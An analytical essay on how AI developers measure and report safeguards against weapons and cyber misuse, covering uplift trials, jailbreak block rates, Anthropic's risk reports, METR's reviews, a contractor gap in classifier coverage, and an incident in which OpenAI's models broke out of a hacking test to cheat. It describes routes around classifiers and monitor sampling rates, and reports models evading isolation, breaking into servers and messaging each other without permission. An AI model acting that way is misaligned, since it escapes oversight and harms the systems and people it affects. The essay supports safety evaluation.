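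Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to limit the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

These numbers can make the mitigation look weak or strong. The model kept more than four-fifths of its gain over its predecessor, which suggests that filtering did little. But it also failed twice as many tasks as it would have without filtering, 19% instead of 9.5%. Which reading is right depends on which tasks it now fails. The filter may prevent many attacks if real attackers cannot do those tasks for themselves, but hardly any if they can do them by hand or avoid them. The new model is still far better at the test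 than its predecessor, so the threat can grow even when a mitigation works.

### Limits that developers concede

The companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges these weaknesses. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes five kinds of measure that members use or study, and the known problems with each.

| Kind of mitigation | Limits the Forum describes |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous knowledge from the model | Useful and dangerous knowledge overlap; the model may work out what the filter removed; a user can supply the missing material; further training can restore it |
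| Training the model to refuse or behave well | Jailbreaks still work; a few dozen harmful training examples can undo it; an overcautious model refuses legitimate questions |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Some miss a task that an attacker splits into harmless-looking parts or spreads over several accounts; human review is slow; keeping logs raises privacy concerns |
| Limits on who gets access | Attackers may open several accounts; detailed monitoring may be unsuitable for customers who do sensitive work |
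| Helping outside defenders | The developer doesn't control those defences; shared information might also help attackers |

The Forum recommends using several layers because no single measure is reliable, but this works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. It also admits that the field has no reliable way to assess how well training has aligned a model. Its list is useful for checking a company's claims, but it gives few figures for how often each failure happens, so readers can't use it to decide which layer to strengthen.

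The Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, for example by allowing them more requests. If a well-equipped tester fails, a less well-equipped attacker will probably fail too. But if the tester succeeds, the developer still has to estimate how many real attackers could do the same.

### Trials with novices

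Researchers can measure uplift by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus. A random half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

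Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, success was estimated to be about 1.4 times as likely with AI. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

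This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It was still far larger than earlier laboratory studies, such as the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work.

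Hong and colleagues ran the models in their trial without safety classifiers. That was a sensible choice for measuring the threat, but the trial therefore can't show how much the classifiers would have reduced it.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested AI with its safeguards left on. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that people can solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose a little over threefold, from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The paper's summary reports that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

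The safeguards didn't seem to hinder most participants with AI, 89.6% of whom gave no indication of difficulty with them. This is limited evidence, because participants who never mentioned a safeguard may never have encountered one, and many of the problems may be ones that a model ought to help with. Participants could also switch between several companies' models, so a refusal from one did not have to stop them. Allowing this is realistic, but it makes it impossible to judge any one company's safeguards.

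To measure what a safeguard contributes, a trial needs three groups. Suppose a share *i* of people succeed with the internet alone, *u* with an unprotected model, and *g* with the same model behind its safeguards. The share of the uplift that the safeguards remove is then

1 − (*g* − *i*) / (*u* − *i*).

Zhang and colleagues report *i* (5%) and *g* (17%), but not *u*. If unprotected models would also have brought people to 17%, the safeguards removed none of the uplift; if unprotected models would have brought them to 40%, the safeguards removed about two-thirds of it. Hong and colleagues report *i* and *u*, but the two are too close to show any uplift for a safeguard to remove. Because the studies used different tasks, neither can supply the other's missing number.

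Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test before and after a mitigation. The researchers recruited 527 novices to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

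Amazon set its criteria for "material uplift" in advance. The improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the scoring scale on at least one measure, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model on examples targeting the problem and updated its content filter. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

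This is the right kind of experiment, but the paper's conclusion describes the retest in one sentence and gives no figures. Readers would need to know the number of participants, because a small study is less likely to detect a real effect and so more likely to stay below a criterion that requires statistical significance. They would also need to know whether participants tried to get around the new filter or gave up at the first refusal.

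Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares two open-weight models in a trial with 20 novices. The mean score was 0.4 with the company's own model, Beam, and 6.6 with Kimi K3. The score with Beam might be so low because the model refused to help or because it didn't know enough. The reason matters for an open-weight model because someone can cheaply train the refusals away. Reflection AI did not design its filtering of Beam's training data to remove weapons material, so refusals may explain much of the low score. Comparing two models also can't show whether either helps more than the internet does.

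None of these studies randomly assigned people to use the same model with and without its safeguards.

### From a block rate to harm

Without such a trial, a company has to estimate the effect on harm from its block rate, and the estimate depends heavily on what happens after a block. In the first classifier tests, the block rate was 14% without classifiers and 95% with them. If a novice needs 30 answers and every attempt is independent, the novice would need an average of about 35 attempts without classifiers and 600 with them, of which 570 would be blocked.

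If each attempt takes a minute and being blocked has no other consequence, the classifiers turn about half an hour of work into ten hours. Hardly anyone planning a mass killing would give up over that. But if the company also closes an account after every ten blocked attempts, and opening a new one takes a day, the same 570 failures would delay the novice by 57 days. In this made-up example, the block rate is 95% in both cases, and account bans cause nearly all of the delay in the second.

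The attempts may not be independent. A novice who finds a universal jailbreak can use it for all 30 questions, so the safeguards delay the novice only by the time it takes to find or copy one. The hours needed to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty are therefore more informative about a long project than a block rate is. The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses this kind of measurement.

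Retries make a large difference. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten tries at prompt injection, which means giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. If the tries were independent, the safeguards would be blocking about 93% of them. A developer could then truthfully report either that it stops 93% of attacks or that half of skilled attackers get through within ten tries, and the public would probably react very differently to the two statements.

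An attacker who gives up on one model can use something else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone has a 10% chance of success with a company's unprotected model, 8% with the best open-weight model and 2% with only the internet. Perfect safeguards on the company's model would lower the chance only to 8%, because the attacker would switch to the open-weight model. If the open-weight model gave only a 3% chance, the same safeguards would lower it to 3%. The value of a safeguard can change when a competitor releases a model, even if the block rate stays the same. Some traffic has accidentally bypassed classifiers, and none of these calculations apply to it.

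A block rate can also understate the benefit. Some people may never attempt misuse because they expect the company to catch them, and a blocked request may alert the company to someone dangerous. Paid testers have permission to attack the system and no reason to fear the police, so a bounty can't measure either effect.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate residual risk much as Clymer and colleagues do, by combining test results with experts' judgements about attackers. The researchers and developers then vary each input to see which affects the estimate most. This method is better than treating a block rate as a measure of safety, but it still depends heavily on the experts' judgements.

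### What can replace a full test

Researchers cannot directly test whether a safeguard reduces the threat. Gupta and colleagues point out that researchers must never let participants carry out their plans, so experts can only predict whether a plan would work. Real attackers would not volunteer for a trial, and catastrophic attacks are too rare for researchers to measure a safeguard's effect by counting them. If a safeguard halved the rate of an attack that otherwise happened once in 20 years, decades could pass before anyone noticed.

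This argument is sound, but it only rules out testing the final harm. It doesn't excuse a company from testing how long its safeguards hold out, or how much a novice can do with and without them. Car makers learn a lot from crash tests with dummies, and they can use records of real crashes to check whether the dummies are realistic. AI researchers have no comparable records for catastrophic attacks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says it isn't yet known whether randomised controlled trials (RCTs) overestimate or underestimate the real-world effects of AI in biology.

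Researchers can measure practical skill with harmless laboratory work instead of dangerous work, as the trial by Hong and colleagues did. Testing a safeguard this way is harder, because a good classifier should let harmless biology through. One solution would be to train a classifier to treat a harmless procedure as forbidden. Anthropic's method should make this feasible, since its researchers can change what a classifier blocks by rewriting the constitution. Volunteers could then attempt the procedure with the internet alone, with an unprotected model or with a protected one, where they would be allowed to try to get around the classifier. The results would provide all three numbers in the formula without teaching the volunteers anything dangerous, although they might be less determined than a real attacker.

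Expert scoring of written plans covers more of the route to an attack, including steps that no laboratory could allow, but experts may overrate a plan that reads well. Companies could also replace some of the guesses in their risk models with data from their own records on how many people try again after a block, how long they continue and how often someone with a closed account comes back. Those records would leave out anyone the company never detected, and most of the people in them would be curious or annoyed customers. The records would still be a better basis for estimating persistence than expert opinion alone.

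These trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and developers had released newer models by then. GovAI recommends running such trials every six months, and says the main obstacle is finding people who can organise them, more than the cost. It also wants researchers to start designing trials for experts, because an AI model might help experts in ways that a study of beginners would miss. It advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

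## Company risk reports and what outside reviewers found

Estimating risk requires combining test results with a description of the attackers and a judgement about what they would do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) attempts this for all the company's models together, including those that only its staff can use. It has a chapter on each of four threats, which describes the threat, names the relevant models, summarises what they can do, lists mitigations and rates the remaining risk.

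| Threat | Mitigations listed | Rating of remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Monitoring of research ability, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers, access controls, weight security and others | Very low but not negligible |
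| Better-resourced groups make novel weapons | Monitoring of capabilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Each rating is meant to apply both to the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The summary gives no probabilities for the ratings.

The mitigations listed in the second and fourth rows mostly detect danger and would not stop anyone from making a novel weapon. The low ratings in those rows depend on inability arguments, which will weaken as models improve. The sabotage chapter covers eight pathways, from weakened safety research to a model copying itself out of the company. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a separate Anthropic report on the same threat.

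### Known weapons, link by link

The chapter on known chemical and biological weapons comes closest to covering all six links. The threat is an individual or small group with modest resources who wants to commit mass murder. Anthropic prioritizes biological agents that could start a pandemic. It thinks chemical attackers would need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give others a chance to detect them. GovAI noticed that the company's policy omits radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic explains in a footnote that people trying to make these weapons mainly lack materials, whereas knowledge can do much more to speed up chemical or biological work.

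Anthropic expects such a project to take months and a non-expert to need dozens of answers, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that don't degrade the answers. It lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help, one of which it redacted. The other seven are using a publicly known jailbreak, finding one alone, buying one, exploiting an account that is exempt from the classifiers, stealing the model's weights, using weights that another thief has released, and piecing together answers to innocent-looking questions.

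The public text gives much better evidence for some protections than for others.

| Protection | What it acts on | Evidence of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Dangerous answers through the ordinary product | Attacks by paid testers; no publicly known universal jailbreak found since May 2025 |
| Offline monitoring | Jailbreaks already in use | None; Anthropic has "de-emphasized" it |
| Access controls | Misuse of exempt accounts | A description of the vetting, but no test of it |
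| Bug bounty | Jailbreaks nobody has reported | More than 100 active participants a month |
| Threat intelligence | Jailbreaks and stolen access keys offered online | No universal jailbreaks found, possibly because the searchers could not get into the right places |
| Rapid response | Continued use of a known jailbreak | Unfavourable: repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped |
| Weight security | Copying a model to run it without classifiers | A description of the controls, but no test results in this chapter |

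Only the classifiers have substantial evidence that they work at their own step. The bounty and the threat intelligence mainly serve to produce that evidence. Anthropic redacted a whole section of the list, so there may be an eighth protection.

The record on jailbreaks is useful because it comes from a product in use. Anthropic had predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would exist on no more than one day in every five to ten. That would have been modest protection, because at that rate an attacker on a ten-week project would have had a working jailbreak on 7 to 14 days, enough to ask dozens of questions saved up in advance. Anthropic learned of no such public jailbreak in more than six months. Testers found private ones. The company had fixed all but the most recent by the time it published, but it doesn't publish how long the fixes took.

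This is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic searches well for jailbreaks. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed commentary on the company's next report, concludes that the UK government's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, the bounty may have produced few findings partly because of who took part. In 2025 Anthropic had also valued offline monitoring as a way to discover jailbreaks in real use. By cutting back on it, the company gave up a possible source of evidence about jailbreaks that attackers do not disclose.

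Accounts exempt from the classifiers are a larger gap in the evidence. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users have them. Anthropic also offers a government version, without requiring classifiers, to anyone with the right US security clearance and access to secret networks. Millions of people have such clearances, although the government vets them and the networks are isolated. The classifier results don't apply to any of these users. Anthropic relies on vetting, continued monitoring and searches for leaked access keys, but reports no test in which someone tries to get an exemption under false pretences.

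Anthropic also has evidence about how dangerous its models would be without safeguards. In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, 2.53 times the 25% scored by people with only the internet. Every participant still made critical mistakes. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protection was a ratio of 2.8. But the 63% had a margin of 13 points either way. That margin alone puts the ratio anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below the threshold.

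Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. It reserves such trials for weaker models that might not need the stronger safeguards. This makes sense for deciding whether to switch on the classifiers, since Opus 4.6 has them anyway. It works less well for rating the remaining risk, which depends on how much help someone gets after getting past the classifiers. Weaker models lack these classifiers and can score only slightly below a test's threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on a virology task where the threshold was 0.8.

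The chapter depends heavily on the assumption that attackers need sustained help. Anthropic admits that a novice might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out alone, and says it would be less confident in its safeguards if that were the case. Mowshowitz thinks a single conversation could greatly help someone stuck on just one step.

Anthropic does not explain in the chapter how this evidence leads to the phrase "very low but not negligible". Its May 2025 report on the same safeguards had already said that it was difficult to set a precise target for how robust they should be. Readers can follow nearly all of the reasoning, but the last step is Anthropic's own judgment, made in February, that its case was strong enough to meet its own recommendation for the industry.

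### Automated research and METR's objections

Anthropic argues in its chapter on automated research that Opus 4.6 could not replace even entry-level researchers, so it was far from automating all of the company's research. By February, Anthropic's tests were no longer much use for showing this. The model had reached or approached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out entry-level ability. The argument therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

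METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds serious weaknesses in the employee survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous "unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low.

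The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Anthropic told them in the title and introduction that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a label above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five respondents at first gave a less reassuring answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR counted this as a significant problem in its original review, but dropped it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

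METR's broader objection is that Anthropic tested for the wrong event. Even if Anthropic is right about full automation, AI could greatly accelerate research without automating all of it. In METR's example, AI systems write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. To use invented numbers, if choosing a direction took a tenth of a project's time and AI made everything else almost instant, research would go nearly ten times as fast, provided there was enough computing power.

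METR also wanted a reason to believe that AI research would become dangerous before other fields, since Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for them. METR thought it probably would, but found no explicit argument for this.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. The evidence from public use did not exist until Anthropic released the model, so it supports the release decision only in hindsight.

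### What changed in August

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026, covering events up to July 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes two changes to the ratings. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from very low to low. It also retroactively raised February's rating for known weapons from very low to low, after discovering that some contractors had been using its models without the biological classifiers. In February, Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

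The rating for automated research seems to have risen as well. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes it as staying at "low", but February's table lists it as "very low". The risk from novel weapons remains low, with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic attributed the new misalignment rating to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In one set of tests by the AI Security Institute, models with their usual safeguards removed acted against real targets on the internet. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. This is a reasonable response to surprising events, but it means the written argument did not determine the rating.

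Mowshowitz sets out the argument in detail. Anthropic divides the risk from misaligned models into three sources: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. It then splits each source into three factors. In symbols, the total is

Σₖ *p*ₖ × *h*ₖ × *u*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the probability that misalignment of kind *k* occurs, *h*ₖ is the expected harm if it does, and *u*ₖ is the share of that harm that the mitigations fail to prevent.

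Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. Several of the estimates could also fail together, because they rest on the same claim that current models are bad at doing harmful things in secret. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic rates one component of the risk, misalignment that somebody creates on purpose, as low. The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its components, so by Anthropic's own rating it cannot be "very low".

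The other objection is that Anthropic explains why each of the eight sabotage pathways is unlikely and treats the list as sufficient. Mowshowitz compares this to testing a model on questions it has already seen, because the eight pathways would be good evidence about unexpected ones only if Anthropic had not prepared an answer for each. The contractors' access to unfiltered models, which belongs to a different chapter, shows why this matters.

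The August report also contains figures that could serve as control indicators. One monitor reads a quarter of the potentially important actions taken by common coding agents inside the company, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. If the sampling is independent, an agent that takes 100 harmful steps in that other traffic has about an 18% chance that the monitor reads any of them. A second filter then reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but Mowshowitz notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. These figures are more informative than the word "low", and Anthropic could report them again in the next edition to show whether coverage improves.

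For automated research, Anthropic added a test made from problems its staff had already solved. Model 2, an unreleased model, found the root cause of 62.8% of them, and Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its researchers would reach about 85%. The test leaves out problems an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could solve reliably, so the score understates how much of this work AI can do. Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. This partly answers METR, because it addresses acceleration as well as full automation.

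### Safeguards without a chapter

Offensive cyber is not one of the threats in the August report, so it has no chapter or rating. The security blog's commentary complains that cyber still drove more of the changes than any other subject. It is a reason for the misalignment rating and for a plan to keep customers' data for 30 days so that Anthropic can detect attacks spread over many requests. It is also one of the abilities Anthropic tests when checking its defences against rivals who train models on Claude's answers. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability, and offers the same model to the public as Fable 5, with broader classifiers.

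Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to include in Anthropic's risk report, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with the threat in practice. The report describes several cyber safeguards but not the attackers, the pathways or the remaining risk.

### Outside checks on the weapons ratings

Anthropic does give some probabilities for novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it gives each potential attacker a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single attacker. Anthropic's overall figures, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times as high, which would fit about ten potential attackers.

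Mowshowitz considers several of these inputs too low, especially the chance that someone accidentally releases a finished weapon. A 2% chance per decade of something far worse than COVID-19 would also be a very large risk by most standards. The estimate may be badly wrong, but critics can identify which factor is wrong, which they couldn't do with a one-word rating.

The new wording of the threshold for novel weapons may already have affected a decision. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give significant help to the relevant attackers, which was the old threshold, but do not meet the new one.

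In September 2026, outside researchers examined the public evidence for Anthropic's decision that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, also fell short of this threshold. They agreed that it probably did. However, the decision depended largely on the opinions of a few specialists, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

The researchers also questioned an RNA sequence design test. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model could use up to one million tokens. The researchers estimated that this gave the people two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. Their main concern was that Anthropic had let outsiders test an early version of the model for other risks, such as autonomy, but had disclosed no equivalent check for chemical and biological weapons.

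The researchers suggested a better approach, which SecureBio had described in its review of a recent Anthropic risk report. An assessor would see all the private data behind a decision, get answers to follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. SecureBio has the expertise for this work, but it is not a complete outsider, because Anthropic consulted it on the threat models in the February report and used tests that SecureBio had helped develop. Someone who had no part in the threat model might be more likely to notice a missing pathway.

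### What other companies publish

The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers some of the same topics, but only for that release, so it doesn't rate the combined risk from all of OpenAI's models, including unreleased ones. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming argues from a model's inability to scheme, so it offers little evidence about mitigations.

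The companies also differ in the kind of evidence they give on biological risk. Epoch AI, a research group, found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of the biological tests in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. These tests make models easy to compare, but they measure what a model knows, so a safeguard could fail completely without changing the score.

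The closest thing to a common risk report is an outside review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might be misaligned. It did not set out to assess misuse by customers, so the report does not compare the companies' protections against weapons-making.

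### Redactions and reviewers' access

A company's report on itself is most believable when it admits something embarrassing. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling a risk low, but it had little reason to invent a failure that forced it to correct its own rating. The correction also shows that an honest report can be wrong, because nothing suggests that Anthropic knew about the gap in February. An outside reviewer who read that report without redactions would probably have missed the gap too, because finding it required tracing which traffic actually passed through the classifiers.

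In August, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its model weights and redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. Readers know that most of the controls have some weakness or exception but can't tell whether one attacker could exploit several at once. Publishing the details might help a thief, so the reasonable solution is for someone trustworthy to read them and say whether they change the conclusion.

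For the August report, Anthropic gave part of the review to Claude. An instance of Mythos 5 spent 24 minutes searching internal messages, documents and code for anything the draft misrepresented or hid. It described the misalignment chapter as largely faithful, but said one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. They were useful, but as Claude acknowledged, a model made by Anthropic can't provide independent assurance about Anthropic's models.

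Human reviewers have gained more access over the past year. For a pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. When METR reviewed the automated-research chapter in spring 2026, it received private documents and could question staff. Anthropic kept the right to veto publication but did not use it, and made no redactions. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. The trust can also request a review, but had not done so for the August report.

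In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six received company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer block the findings, although it can still require some redactions. Evaluators with this access could, in principle, look for ways to bypass a safeguard, which a reviewer who only reads a finished report cannot do.

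The public may still see little of what outside reviewers find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on it. This is better than omitting the evidence silently, because readers know how much of the assessment they must take on trust, but they still cannot check the reasoning.

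Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify many METR employees from assessing Anthropic.

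METR publicly rejected much of Anthropic's reasoning in its review of the automated-research chapter, which is some evidence against the charge that the two are too close. But METR accepted the conclusion, so the review doesn't show what would happen if METR found a model too dangerous to release. METR could only publish that finding, because it lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor.

Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. More evaluators would ease the staff shortage but would not settle who pays them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them independently.

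## Incidents in which safeguards missed part of the threat

Outside reviewers can only assess the threats and safeguards that somebody thinks to show them, but incidents reveal some of the others. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published detailed accounts of failures in which their safeguards were absent, switched off or designed for a different situation.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

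In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback on the answers. The Next Web, quoting Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, says about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

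The cause was a flag, a marker attached to each request, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers never saw the traffic. A bow-tie diagram would have shown the classifiers and the monitoring as two barriers, even though a single setting disabled them both.

The remaining safeguard was the vetting of contractors, which Anthropic had delegated to outside vendors. According to the risk report, many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning the attackers in Anthropic's threat model for known weapons. Anthropic concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

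Coverage failed because some traffic never reached the classifiers. Anthropic had named the threat, described the pathway and paid people to spend thousands of hours attacking the classifiers, but the results of that testing did not apply to this traffic. The gap adds to *u* in the formula for uncovered traffic, and a better classifier cannot reduce *u*.

The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic found the gap. After finding it, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had typed for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and about 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations whose content had both legitimate and dangerous uses, but no clearly concerning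 misuse.

This review is weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. Red-teamers ask for dangerous help as part of their job, so an attacker who had taken such a job would have produced transcripts much like everyone else's, and a reader might have taken them for ordinary work. A random sample could also have missed them entirely. If ten of the 378 transcripts had come from an attacker, a sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time.

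Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This is somewhat reassuring because Anthropic expects a weapons project to need dozens of answers. But an attacker could have spread a project over many short conversations, and contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each.

The apparent lack of misuse doesn't show that the classifiers are unnecessary either. If one person in a million would attempt such a project, a group of 50,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including such a person, so we would expect to find nobody with or without classifiers.

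Anthropic raised its rating of February's weapons risk from very low to low and said the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agrees that this is the main worry. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route around them instead of a jailbreak.

Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms in April 2026, through an outside tip. For several weeks, a few contractors had had unauthorised access to its models and used them for things outside their assigned work. For about two of those weeks, the access included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but an attacker would also have had the weeks before the tip to use the models.

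### OpenAI's models break out of a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems, largely because they were looking for ways to cheat on the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

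Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for hacking. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it wanted to measure the models' full ability. This is a good reason, since refusals would have lowered the scores.

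But other protections were missing too, and some could have been added without affecting the scores. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. The test also lacked ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI later found that adding these could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

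So many safeguards were switched off or missing that the test depended heavily on isolation. OpenAI had told the models to find and exploit security flaws, and the isolation failed because the models discovered previously unknown flaws.

### Did OpenAI's threat model cover internal testing?

OpenAI's threat model only partly covered this kind of harm. The Preparedness Framework already treated a misaligned model as a danger, but it required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had rated Sol High.

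OpenAI ran these tests to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need after release. The missing pathway was harm caused by the test itself, with no human attacker or customer involved.

Nobody died, and the losses came nowhere near the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe harm, so the incident fell outside the harms the framework is meant to prevent. But a more capable model could cause much worse harm in a similar way. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says its models' abilities now make a loss of control possible.

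OpenAI also looked for causes in the models' behaviour. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. During the incident, the models exchanged messages without permission, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. OpenAI concluded that models rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. Training may have made this worse by sometimes rewarding models for cheating. Some copies of the models refused to join in, and a few wrote that the activity was unethical.

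This explanation suggests mitigations at an earlier step than isolation. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken. A company could also remove impossible tasks from its tests, although it may not know which ones are impossible.

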